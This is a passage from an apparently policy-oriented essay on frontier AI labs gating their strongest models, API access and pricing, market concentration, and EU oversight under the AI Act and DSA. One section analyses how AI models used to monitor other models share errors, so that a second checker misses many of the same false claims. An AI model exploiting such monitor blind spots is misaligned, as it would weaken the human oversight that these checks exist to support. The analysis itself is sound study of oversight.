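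On August 17, The Information reported, after interviewing frontier lab researchers and app developers, that people in the industry were openly asking whether labs would keep selling their best models through APIs. The report followed The Information's June article *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners* and a related briefing, both of which covered customers' fears about Anthropic's competing apps. 龙 gives a detailed account in Chinese in *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？* ("Will Anthropic and OpenAI stop selling their most advanced AI technology to businesses?").

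Misuse is one of three reasons it gives for tighter access. The Trump administration had pressed both labs to release some models in stages. Labs may also weaken a public model at particular tasks, as Anthropic did with Fable. If criminals got past the safeguards and did serious damage, a lab might decide it was safer to cut off outside access to its most advanced models altogether.

Distillation is another safety reason for restricting access. Anthropic argued in a risk report that a distilled copy of a model could inherit its dangerous abilities without its safeguards, so even a well-guarded model might cause harm indirectly. But a former Anthropic researcher told The Information that preventing distillation completely was basically impossible. Supporters of open models argued that copies can also help defenders, citing Hugging Face's use of an open-weight model to investigate the attack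 on its systems.

Labs can also fight distillation by sharing information to detect it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already doing this in April, according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026). Sharing information can expose someone who spreads requests over several labs, and it harms honest developers less than weakening the model for everyone.

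The last reason to restrict access is commercial advantage. Some investors had warned developers that Anthropic might keep its best technology for its own apps, which could earn more than the API. Doing so would be costly, because the API brings in billions of dollars, and it would invite a large antitrust investigation, because Anthropic leads the API market. Like Cursor, the legal software company Harvey had begun training its own models so that it would depend less on the labs.

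The report also claims that labs don't have to apply the same downgrades when they use these models in their own products. This fits Claude Security, which runs on Mythos while most outside developers get Fable. It fits Anthropic's ordinary apps much less well, because the launch post describes the filters as part of Fable 5, which Claude subscribers also received. Someone asking about hacking in the Claude app should therefore have been passed to Opus 4.8 too.

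龙 includes no reply from either lab. Anthropic said publicly in June that it wanted to bring advanced abilities to as many users as possible, as quickly and safely as it could. OpenAI made a similar public commitment when it announced Astra's limits.

Their later actions are better evidence. In September, OpenAI offered Astra to API developers as well as ChatGPT customers. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Anthropic's Hard Cap vs OpenAI's Soft Touch* that OpenAI also halved the price of new models for customers who reach them through intermediaries. Six months earlier, the code-review service CodeRabbit had bought most of its AI from Anthropic, but by October OpenAI was its main supplier. A lab that stopped selling its best model would lose such customers to a competitor that still sold its own. If both stopped, though, developers would have fewer alternatives.

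Labs have also refused to supply particular companies for openly commercial reasons, as Anthropic did with Windsurf. The State of AI reports that OpenAI has since stopped supplying Cursor, which now belongs to a rival lab, and that app developers' contracts rarely guarantee continued access to a model. Parekh still listed Cursor among Anthropic's biggest customers in October.

### Claude subscriptions in other companies' tools

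Anthropic sells Claude per use or by flat monthly subscription. Parekh recounts that in April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting people use these subscriptions for heavy work in third-party AI agents. They could still pay per use through the API, but that could cost far more. Claude Code remained available at the flat price, which gave it an advantage over rival coding tools.

Parekh explains Anthropic's tough pricing for large businesses by its lead over OpenAI, a shortage of computing power and the need to show investors good margins. The shortage and the need for good margins could also explain the subscription rule. To illustrate why the shortage matters, suppose a subscription costs 100 dollars a month. A typical subscriber uses as much of Claude as 60 dollars would buy through the API, while someone who leaves an agent running day and night uses 900 dollars' worth. If 5% of subscribers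 do this, the average subscriber uses 102 dollars' worth, which is more than the subscription price.

That small loss exists only at API prices, which include a profit. Parekh reports that Anthropic told a business partner its gross margin was about 75%, so the computing behind the average subscription would cost about 26 dollars. Anthropic would lose 125 dollars on each heavy user and still make money on subscriptions overall. But when computing power is scarce, serving a heavy user may mean turning away an API customer who would have paid 900 dollars.

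Anthropic limited its own subscribers' access when capacity was short. It offered Fable 5 to API customers without a time limit from the first day, but planned to remove it from subscriptions after two weeks and charge subscribers extra for it. That planned restriction favored third-party apps over Anthropic's own, so the shortage was probably real.

But cost doesn't fully explain a rule that applies only to other companies' tools. An agent that runs all night in Claude Code also uses a lot of computing power, and a monthly usage limit would restrict heavy use in any tool. Anthropic could defend the difference by showing that Claude Code needs less computing power for the same work, for example because it reuses earlier results more efficiently.

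Abuse detection is a weaker justification. Claude Code can report to Anthropic whether a person approved each command, and a third-party tool may not, so the lab has some reason to prefer its own app. Yet Anthropic allows the third-party tool if the customer pays API prices, even though the tool reports no additional information. If the missing information were the main problem, Anthropic could offer the flat price to any tool that supplied it.

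### When a gate is worth its cost

Besanson treats gated release and worse service as separate forms of foreclosure, because gated release gives rivals a less capable model rather than a slower version of the same one. Two numbers describe the gate. The tier gap, τ, is the difference in ability between the gated and public models, divided by the gated model's ability. In the hospital example, τ = (90 − 60)/90, or about 0.33. κ is the share of paying customers without access to the gated model. The lab's gain from foreclosure rises with τ if κ is above zero, and with κ if τ is above zero.

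For Mythos in April, Besanson puts τ at 0.25–0.40 and κ at 0.95. Their product is 0.24–0.38, above the 0.2 threshold at which Besanson suggests regulators should pay attention if the lab has not been open about the gate.

However, κ is a poor measure of whom a gate hurts. Anthropic has more than 300,000 business customers, according to Besanson's sources, so by the paper's definition κ was above 0.999 both before and after Anthropic expanded Glasswing from about 50 to 200 organizations. Counting only companies that compete with the lab's own app would be more useful. If ten such companies sell code scanners and the lab admits four, the figure is 0.6.

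Besanson's proof also assumes that the lab's own app uses the gated model. While Anthropic's scanner, Claude Security, ran on Opus 4.8, Mythos could only have helped other companies' security products compete with it. The argument for foreclosure became much stronger when Anthropic put Mythos into the scanner. Besanson adds that the lab keeps gaining as long as it withholds the model, but that assumes no other lab catches up. Anthropic expected many companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

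A gate can be good for society even if the lab profits from it. Let E be the harm to expect from releasing the model to everyone, and let G be the share of that harm which the gate prevents. The total benefit to society is then

W = market surplus − E(1 − G)

The appendix to Besanson's paper adds the harm that still gets through a gate when it should subtract it. With the sign corrected, the gate is worthwhile if E × G is greater than the market surplus it destroys.

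Suppose that E is 10 and that the gate costs the market 3, because customers have to use worse or more expensive products. If the gate prevents half the harm, society gains 5 and loses 3, so the gate pays. If it prevents a fifth, society gains 2 and loses 3, so the gate fails. The break-even point is G = 0.3. (With the printed sign, the less effective gate would look better, and a gate that prevented all harm would look worse than having no gate.)

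A gate can pass this test without being the best one the lab could have chosen. If the lab could admit rival security companies and still prevent half the harm, and doing so would reduce the market loss from 3 to 2, the narrower gate would be better than no gate by 2, but the wider gate would be better than no gate by 3. Excluding the rivals would then leave society worse off by 1 without making anyone safer.

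The answer can also change over time. If criminals can get a similar model elsewhere, G might fall from 0.5 to 0.2, and a gate that was worthwhile in April would be a mistake by December. If defenders have fixed the most serious flaws by then, E will be smaller too. Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the program's first two months, but Anthropic said in June that finding flaws had become easier than checking and fixing them. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations would need such abilities, while about 200 were in the program. A gate may prevent less harm than it seems to if it denies access to so many defenders.

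### Three conditions for a gate

Besanson would presume a restriction on access legitimate if the lab meets three conditions. The lab must publish its reason for the restriction. It must give access to everyone with a comparable legitimate need, without excluding competitors for commercial reasons. And it must publish the technical conditions for wider release and review them regularly.

| Restriction | Published purpose | Fair choice of partners | Stated path to release |
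|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | Yes | Partly: some competitors got in | Yes, but without a measurable threshold |
| Fable's limits on AI development | Only in the system card at first | No: the verification programs cover security and life sciences | None beyond a general hope to narrow the filters |
| Astra's strongest hacking abilities | Yes | Unclear: OpenAI has not named the testers | Daybreak Blue comes next, without a date |

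Besanson concluded in April that Glasswing met all three conditions, citing the presence of Google and Microsoft among the partners. But Google is a major investor in Anthropic, and both companies resell its models, so Anthropic had other reasons to include them. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are better evidence of fairness, because they sell security products and have no such prominent ties to Anthropic. Even they may not be on equal terms with Claude Security, because permission to scan one's own code with Mythos isn't enough for a company that wants to scan its customers' code.

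Anthropic had a path to general release, but it was vague. On June 2, the company said it had "yet to develop" safeguards good enough for a general release. One week later, it released Fable 5 and called its safeguards robust enough. Anthropic may well have finished testing in between, but it had published no threshold that outsiders could use to check. The release also left out the abilities that matter most to rival security companies, which still had to apply for them in November.

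The limits on AI development meet the conditions least well. Anthropic's launch post did not mention them, and an American startup had no program it could apply to in order to show that it was not a foreign adversary. The subscription rule also meets the conditions poorly because it is mainly about price, and ordinary competition law is a better way to judge it.

The conditions also don't measure how much harm a gate prevents. A lab could publish a sincere purpose, admit its rivals fairly and review the gate every quarter, yet prevent only 20% of the harm. Besanson says the conditions separate gates that prevent some harm from those that prevent almost none, but in the example above a gate had to prevent at least 30% of the harm to be worthwhile.

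### Evidence of safety or foreclosure

A regulator could estimate G with simulated attackers. Suppose they complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks with the gated model. If they complete 30 with the filtered version and whatever else they can download or buy, the gate prevents half the harm. If they complete 50, the gate prevents only about 17%, and the case for it is weak.

The lab's application records would help a regulator judge whether it chose fairly. Suppose 200 applicants meet the same security standards, and half of them compete with the lab's own app. If the lab approves 80 of the competitors and 80 of the others after similar waits, it is probably treating competitors fairly. If it approves only 30 of the competitors and makes them wait months longer, safety is a poor explanation for the difference. The regulator would also have to ask about companies that never applied, since a competitor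 may not want to show its plans to the lab.

Besanson proposes giving the same test to customers on both sides of an access restriction and checking whether their scores fall into two distinct groups. This would reveal a secret restriction, such as Fable's hidden limits on AI development at launch, but would not explain a public one like Glasswing, which is meant to produce a gap in scores.

Timing can be more informative. If a lab lifts a restriction as soon as its safeguards pass a published test, safety was probably the real reason for it. If the safeguards pass in March but the lab keeps access restricted until it has launched its own product in September, it needs a better explanation than safety. The same is true if the lab keeps access restricted after another company has released an equally capable model to everyone.

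## How concentration affects shared failures and independent checks

A lab can keep a dangerous ability scarce only while no other company sells it, so scarcity depends on how many companies can build a comparable model. Concentration among model makers is different from vertical integration. If Anthropic and OpenAI merged, there would be one fewer frontier lab, but independent apps could still buy from the merged company. When SpaceX bought Cursor, the number of labs stayed the same, but one fewer independent company was building on their models. An industry could have one lab and thousands of independent apps, or ten labs that each sell only through their own apps.

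### A chain of companies that can each refuse

Some people who worry about dangerous AI want concentration without integration. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* argues that slowing AI down would be easiest if each stage of production had a single company and no company owned two stages. In its example, five separate companies make chips, maintain operating systems, collect training data, train base models and fine-tune them. If any of the five decides that AI is getting frightening, it can withhold its product, and the other four can't get it elsewhere. Having no competitors at their own stage also removes the pressure on companies to race. AI Impacts expects one refusal to make progress harder but not to stop development completely, because there are several ways to make progress.

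Suppose each company independently has a 20% chance of being cautious enough to refuse, and a refusal works only if every company at that stage refuses.

| Industry | Chance that a refusal works |
|---|---|
| One company owns all five stages | 20% |
| One company at each stage, separately owned | 67% |
| One company at one stage, three at each of the others, separately owned | 23% |
| Three companies at each stage, separately owned | 4% |
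| Three companies that each own all five stages | 0.8% |

A single bottleneck gives a refusal roughly the same chance of working as it would have if one company owned every stage, and each extra bottleneck raises that chance. Separate ownership makes a big difference when each stage has one company, but when each stage has three, a refusal is unlikely to work under any ownership. Assuming that the companies decide independently also makes the argument look stronger than it is, because five companies that profit from the same boom may all be reluctant to end it. A company can also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, as Anthropic did when it cut off Windsurf.

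A refusal also works as a check only if it lasts longer than a new competitor takes to enter the market. xAI had one of the three top-ranked models within 17 months of its founding (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). A chip supplier is harder to replace than a model developer. *Concentrating Intelligence*, the same paper, cites an estimate that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-center graphics chips in early 2024. But Google makes its own AI chips, so Nvidia could not stop Google by refusing to sell. Patience (2026), in the industry analyst's newsletter *Edition 15*, expects Microsoft's next chip for running models, due in 2027, to make Microsoft less dependent on Nvidia too. Companies that make their own chips therefore weaken what may be the strongest veto in the supply chain.

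App developers, who don't appear in AI Impacts' example, would have the weakest veto. If one of 40 coding apps rejects a new model as unsafe, it protects its own users, but anyone who wants the model can switch to one of the other 39. A lab that buys an app therefore removes much less of this protection than a lab that stops needing Nvidia.

### Market tipping, in 2023 and since

A market tips when one company gets so far ahead that its rivals give up. In 2023, AI seemed to be heading that way. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, described OpenAI's GPT-4 as well ahead and expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly.

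Vipra and Korinek thought the market would tend to concentrate, mainly because of the cost of training, which for GPT-4 was an estimated $100 million or more. If training costs $100 million and each answer costs one cent to produce, a lab that sells a billion answers has an average cost of 11 cents, while one that sells ten billion has an average cost of 2 cents. The smaller lab can't match the larger one's price without losing money. Scarce chips, data and engineers also make it harder to catch up. Vipra and Korinek also worried that a dominant lab would extend its power into apps. OpenAI had given a few companies, including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, which put their competitors at a disadvantage.

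Concentration could affect safety in either direction. A lab with no close rival has less reason to rush, and a regulator can watch a few labs more easily than many. But monopoly profits can pay for faster development of more dangerous models and for lobbying against regulation.

When Korinek and Vipra revised their paper in September 2024, 14 companies had models that outranked the original GPT-4. The top two models were so close that users would prefer the leader only about 52% of the time. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. The number of developers offering the best performance at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and their models usually kept that position for only a few months.

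Business spending is more concentrated than those counts suggest. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) collects estimates of how large companies divided their spending on language models. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 27%, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. Their combined share rose from 69% to 88%. Vipra and Korinek were right to expect a small group at the top, but no single winner has emerged so far.

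### When many apps use one model

If a thousand apps run on one model, a fault in the model can affect all of them, whoever owns them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a few models now support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one vulnerability could cause failures in several sectors at once.

Sharing a model can make failures happen together without increasing their total number. Imagine ten hospitals whose booking apps each have a 1% chance of failing in any week. If the apps use ten unrelated models, at least one app fails in nearly 10% of weeks, but all ten almost never fail together. If they share a model and it causes all the failures, all ten fail together in 1% of weeks. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but when all ten apps fail together, patients can't book at another hospital instead.

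In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) caution against assuming that uniformity is bad just because a field planted with a single crop can fail all at once. They study decisions such as hiring and lending, and doubt that using one algorithm everywhere makes it more likely that the same people get rejected everywhere. Sharing a model also has an advantage in the hospital example, because the lab can fix all ten apps by repairing that one model.

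Model retirements are a mild real-life example of shared failure, since labs announce them in advance. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved software off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and estimated that developers made 82% of these changes after the shutdown date. In the week after Anthropic shut down each of three Claude models, developers published fixes at 25 times the earlier rate. In a sample of late changes checked by hand, 40% were repairs and most of the rest were planned changes. Late changes were much less common when developers had longer notice. They made up 89% of changes for Anthropic's retirements, which came with 60 to 114 days' notice, compared with 13% for one OpenAI service retired with a year's notice.

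Many of these projects had to make repairs at about the same time, even though they had different owners. Separate ownership therefore doesn't prevent shared failures, but vertical integration can make them worse in three ways.

Common management can cause shared failures. If a lab owns ten apps, its executives can put a faulty update into all of them on the same day, much as OpenAI released one to everyone on ChatGPT in April 2025. Independent developers would adopt the update at different times or not at all.

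The apps may also share filters. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous command in ten. If all ten apps use it, a command that gets past it in one app gets past it in the other nine. If each developer builds its own filter with the same miss rate, and the filters fail independently, a command that gets through in one app has a 10% chance of getting through in each of the other nine. Third-party apps often rely partly on the lab's filters, so the real difference is probably smaller.

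Finally, fewer outsiders can work out where a fault comes from. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) studies open-weight models that several companies host, each with its own safety filters and settings. Researchers can send the same request to each company. A fault that appears at every company probably comes from the model, while a fault that appears at only one probably comes from that company's software. Outsiders can't make this comparison for a model that a lab offers only in its own app.

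### How independent is another lab's model?

Companies increasingly use one AI model to check another. An independent developer might check Claude's work with GPT, while Anthropic might use a second Claude model. The developer's arrangement may be safer, but only if models from different labs make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using existing answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. Two models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, after allowing for features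 such as accuracy. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so this problem may grow as models improve.

A large group of models can share even more errors than comparisons between pairs suggest. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 math problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. With only 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 may also not be real failures, since an error in the answer key would make every model appear to fail. Similarly, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

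Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why a checker from another lab may not help much. Suppose two models judge whether claims are true. The chance that both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Replacing the second model with an equally accurate but less similar one, so that ρ falls to 0.26, reduces this to 8.2%. A modest improvement in the original second model's accuracy, so that it accepts 15% of false claims, helps about as much, reducing the figure to 8.1% with ρ still at 0.36.

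Gorbett and colleagues found those correlations by averaging across pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families. They tested 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. The rate of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with one type of classifier, but 8.4% within and 8.9% across with another.

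An integrated lab could get whatever benefit another lab's model provides by paying to use it as a monitor, without selling its own app. Separate ownership also adds a second group of people with different interests, which these experiments don't measure. Before the April 2025 update, some of OpenAI's testers sensed a problem, and the company launched anyway. A better monitor would not have changed that decision, but another company might have decided differently.

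### Models that a lab keeps for itself

These checks all require outsiders to be able to use the model. But a lab might keep its best model to itself and use it only to run its own businesses and research. Korinek and Vipra describe how this could start an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a lab with a better internal model than its competitors can develop the next one faster and pull further ahead.

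For example, the leading lab might complete 18 months' worth of ordinary research in a year with its private model, while its competitors complete 14 months' worth with the best models on sale. The lead then grows by four months every year. It stops growing if each new improvement is sufficiently harder than the last, because the leader reaches the hard problems first and the others catch up. If the difficulty rises slowly, Korinek and Vipra think one lab could dominate the market. If its AI could also do any intellectual work that people do, they expect the lab's power would extend well beyond the economy into politics.

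Vertical integration can weaken independent checks by giving a lab a way to make money from a model without selling access to it. A lab with no other business has to sell access, which lets customers and researchers see what the model can do. A lab that also owned a drug company could instead use the model to find drugs and sell those. In a small existing example, Anthropic's protein designers used Mythos 5 while most outside biologists had to use a weaker model. An integrated lab could also spend its profits on lobbying and use the model to plan it. Outsiders would see the drugs and the lobbyists but could not test the model. An ordinary app is less worrying in this respect because its users can try the model.

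So far, this argument is mostly about what could happen, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both sold versions of their strongest announced models within months of announcing them. Even a secretive lab needs chips and electricity from other companies, unless it owns those too.

Outsiders can also check internal use if the lab lets them in. Patience reports that Anthropic has started letting independent evaluators work inside the company, use its internal systems, and publish their findings on how it handles safety. They could notice things that no customer would. But their access depends on Anthropic, the company whose power they are supposed to check.

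### Prices, switching and partnerships in 2026

Prices fell sharply in 2026, which suggests that no lab was close to dominating the market, since a lab in that position would have little reason to cut its prices. On September 22, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5.5 performed as well as its flagship Fable 5.1 and cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5 (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). OpenAI charged API customers half the already discounted price of its previous model.

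Both chief executives had just called for a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced models. The new releases were not major advances, so they didn't directly contradict that call, but they show how hard it would be for either lab to hold back alone. That difficulty is the part of AI Impacts' argument that favors having fewer labs.

Open-weight models put further pressure on prices. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025) that these models were 90% cheaper than closed models of similar ability. In October 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which Patience says can run on two desktop computers. A lab that charged too much or cut off an app would lose some customers to models like this. These models also make a refusal less effective, since nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

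Evidence on whether customers switch labs is mixed. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) says that US businesses move easily between labs, citing data from the payments company Ramp that put Anthropic at 41% of the market in May and OpenAI at 39%. But *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that only 11% of business teams changed provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Among the GitHub projects whose new model Kim could identify, 8% moved to a different lab after a model was retired and 16% added a second lab. Demirer and colleagues report that more companies now use several models, but most still concentrate on one.

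Market shares can change a lot even if few customers leave. If total spending doubles from 100 to 200 and a lab's customers keep spending 50, its share falls from 50% to 25%. That is close to what happened to OpenAI's share between 2023 and 2025, but it may not happen as easily again. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that business spending on AI in Ramp's data rose by 1.65% in October, or about 22% a year at that pace. At that rate, a lab that kept all its customers' spending would only slip from 50% to 41% in a year. To gain more than that, challengers would have to win over existing customers, who seem fairly reluctant to move.

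Google is unusual among integrated companies in using a competitor's model. Its new agent for office work chooses between Gemini and Claude for each job, based on quality and cost. Patience thinks whoever makes this choice controls the relationship with the customer. Google could therefore give up some model sales and still gain power as the owner of the app.

In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, the law professor Jonathan Barnett (2026) opposes early intervention, arguing that partnerships between large technology companies and labs have mostly helped competition. Microsoft gave OpenAI money and computing power that venture investors might not have supplied, and OpenAI became a serious competitor to Google. Microsoft has no voting rights in OpenAI, and by October 2025 it had given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and its right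 of first refusal. OpenAI has also licensed its chatbot to Apple. Barnett warns that if regulators blocked such deals, model development might move inside the few companies rich enough to fund it themselves.

This is a good defense of partnerships, but it works largely because they leave the lab independent. It applies much less to a lab whose own apps compete with its customers. Barnett is also judging harm to competition, and companies in a competitive market can still release unsafe products. Competition was weaker among consumer apps than among business suppliers. Barnett cites a figure of about 75% for ChatGPT's share of the US chatbot market in December 2025.

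The OECD brief's findings are more mixed. Its quality-adjusted index of model prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. But three companies had 74% of the cloud market in 2023, and the OECD expects the risks from concentrated inputs and vertical integration to grow. It also warns that large companies could benefit if labs give only selected customers their most capable models. The price index would not reflect this because it covers only models on sale.

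## What power regulators gain and lose

A government has to ask a lab what it does with a model it keeps for itself, or why it launched an update despite its testers' doubts. If the lab owns the app as well as the model, more laws apply to it and it has more to lose by refusing to answer, but the government has fewer other companies to ask.

### One company to hold responsible

Suppose a hospital's booking app deletes 500 appointments, and a regulator can fine a company only if that company was more likely than not at fault. If one lab made both the model and the app, the regulator knows whom to pursue. If three companies were involved, the probability of fault might be 40% for the lab, 35% for the app's developer and 25% for the cloud company. The regulator could not fine any of them, even if it were certain that one was at fault, because none is above 50%.

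A lab that sells to the public must also follow general laws, such as those on advertising, privacy and children's online safety. Many of these laws would otherwise apply only to the businesses that buy from it.

Owning the app also raises the maximum fine a lab can face, because many laws cap fines at a percentage of a company's worldwide sales. Suppose an app collects $100 million a year from its users, and its developer pays $40 million of that to a lab that has no other income. With a 3% cap, a regulator could fine the lab up to $1.2 million and the developer up to $3 million. The total is $4.2 million because the $40 million counts towards both companies' sales. If the lab owned the app, the regulator could fine it up to $3 million. Integration therefore gives the regulator more leverage over the company that can fix the model, but does not necessarily raise the total fine it can impose.

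### Costs that only the lab knows

When a regulator asks for a new safeguard, it usually has to rely on the lab's estimate of the cost. Economists have studied this problem in industries such as electricity and telephones. In *Competition and Regulation in Vertically Related Markets*, Vickers (1995) asked whether a regulator should let a natural monopolist, such as the owner of a power grid, also compete in the market that depends on its network. In his model, the regulator controls the monopolist's price but has incomplete information, and competition in the second market is imperfect.

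Vickers found that integration makes the regulator's job harder, because an integrated monopolist gains by raising its rivals' costs. Integration can also save money, since fewer firms have to pay the fixed costs of operating in the second market. Either effect can be larger, so neither integration nor separation is always better in the model.

A lab can gain more from overstating its costs to a regulator if it also sells its own app. Suppose a lab spends $20 to serve each unit of use, and a regulator that can't check this sets the API price equal to the cost the lab reports. If the lab reports $20, rival app makers buy 40 units and the lab makes no profit on them. If it reports $30, they buy only 30 units, but the lab makes $300. If the lab has its own app, it might also win the customers for the ten lost units and earn $15 on each unit, which would raise its gain from lying to $450.

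No regulator sets API prices today, and the frontier labs compete too closely for any of them to count as a natural monopoly. But a lab could still use safety rules to raise its rivals' costs, by persuading a regulator that every app needs an expensive monitoring system that the lab already has. An honest lab might give the same advice, and a regulator would have trouble telling the two apart, especially if the lab uses one monitoring system for both its model and its app and can decide how much of the cost to assign to each.

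Decisions are also harder to trace inside one company. If an independent app developer emails a lab to ask it to delay an update, both companies have a copy, so an investigator can check one company's records against the other's. If the lab owns the app, the same request might be made aloud in a meeting and never written down.

### Comparing one company with another

A regulator that can't measure a company's costs directly can sometimes infer them from similar companies. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) proposed basing the price each regulated firm receives on the costs of other, identical firms. He compared this to how Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, was paying hospitals by type of diagnosis.

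In the API example, suppose three comparable labs have costs of 19, 20 and 21 dollars per unit. The regulator sets the fourth lab's price at their average, 20 dollars, whatever the fourth lab reports, so the lab gains nothing by reporting 30. The lab also has a good reason to become more efficient, because it keeps what it saves. If it cuts its true cost from 20 to 17 dollars, it keeps 3 dollars per unit, or 120 dollars on 40 units. It would keep none of that if the price followed its own cost.

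The same method could work for safety. A lab might tell a regulator that it can't investigate a reported account in less than 72 hours. If three other companies take 6, 8 and 10 hours, the regulator has grounds to doubt the lab's claim. Shleifer's method can also allow for differences between companies that the regulator can observe, such as the number of reports each one receives.

Vertical integration does less damage to a regulator's ability to compare companies than a merger between labs would. If four labs each buy one coding app, the regulator still has four apps to compare. But if no independent apps remain, it can no longer compare how labs and independent developers handle misuse.

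Yardstick comparisons between labs also measure only relative performance. If every lab misses 80% of the misuse in its app, each will look average. A small group of labs might even agree, openly or not, to avoid outperforming one another.

### Who supervises an app under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides supervision between national authorities and the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The AI Office always supervises general-purpose models. Which authority supervises an app built on such a model depends partly on whether the same company made both.

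The 2024 version of Article 75 of the EU AI Act gave the AI Office power to supervise an AI system (roughly, an app) if the same provider had developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75*, which shows the old and new wording together. The EU strengthened this rule in July 2026 with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

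Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office is the only authority that can enforce the AI Act against a company that makes both an app and the model it uses. The rule now also applies if two companies in the same group made the model and the app. It also covers any AI system that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model. The new powers start on August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

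The Commission's proposal covered only a single provider. Member states' governments added the words about company groups in the negotiating position they adopted in March, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Without those words, a lab might have changed its supervisor simply by putting its app in a sister company.

| App and model | Who supervises the model | Who supervises the app's maker |
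|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, running on GPT | AI Office | AI Office |
| An independent coding app, running on GPT | AI Office | National authority |
| Cursor, running on SpaceX's Grok | AI Office | AI Office |
| Cursor, running on Claude | AI Office | Probably a national authority |

The last two rows are awkward because Article 75 doesn't explain how to treat an app that switches between its owner's model and a competitor's, so SpaceX could dispute who supervises Cursor. A hospital that uses ChatGPT still answers to its national authority for its own duties.

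There are exceptions for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, and for some systems in critical infrastructure, policing, border control, finance and the courts. (Cuatrecasas describes the infrastructure exception as one for biometric systems, but the text refers to point 2 of the Act's list of high-risk uses, and biometrics are in point 1.)

The AI Office has strong powers over an integrated lab. It can order the lab to provide access to an app, explain how the app works and keep relevant data. Its officials can enter the lab's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff, and it can appoint outside auditors. It can make the lab's promises legally binding, and reopen the case if the lab breaks them or has supplied misleading information.

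The EU has in effect responded to integrated companies by concentrating these powers in one office, but this has a drawback. A national authority that suspects ChatGPT of breaking the Act can no longer act alone. It has to send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which has up to four months to say whether it will take the case. An overworked or timid AI Office might have mattered less before, when another authority could have stepped in.

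Those regulators also can't share information as freely as the companies can. The Commission enforces both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. But under the Omnibus, officials may use information from one kind of case in the other only if the company agrees. OpenAI's model and app teams can presumably discuss the same ChatGPT logs without such a restriction.

For now, the AI Office also has few rules to enforce against ordinary apps. The Omnibus postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, the office can act against an app mainly under the Act's bans on certain practices and its transparency rules.

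### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Digital Services Act already places heavier duties on apps with large audiences. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. It must assess and reduce risks, including those to children, elections, public security and users' mental well-being.

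The law also requires designated companies to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's industrial plants did under the system that produced many false reports. But the law limits conflicts of interest, for example by restricting the other work an auditor may do for the company.

Outside researchers gain more. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that researchers vetted by the authorities can request OpenAI's data to study systemic risks or check whether its safeguards work. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the same right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Unvetted researchers can collect whatever ChatGPT's interface makes public. That access is less useful for studying a chatbot than a social network,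 because most conversations with a chatbot are private.

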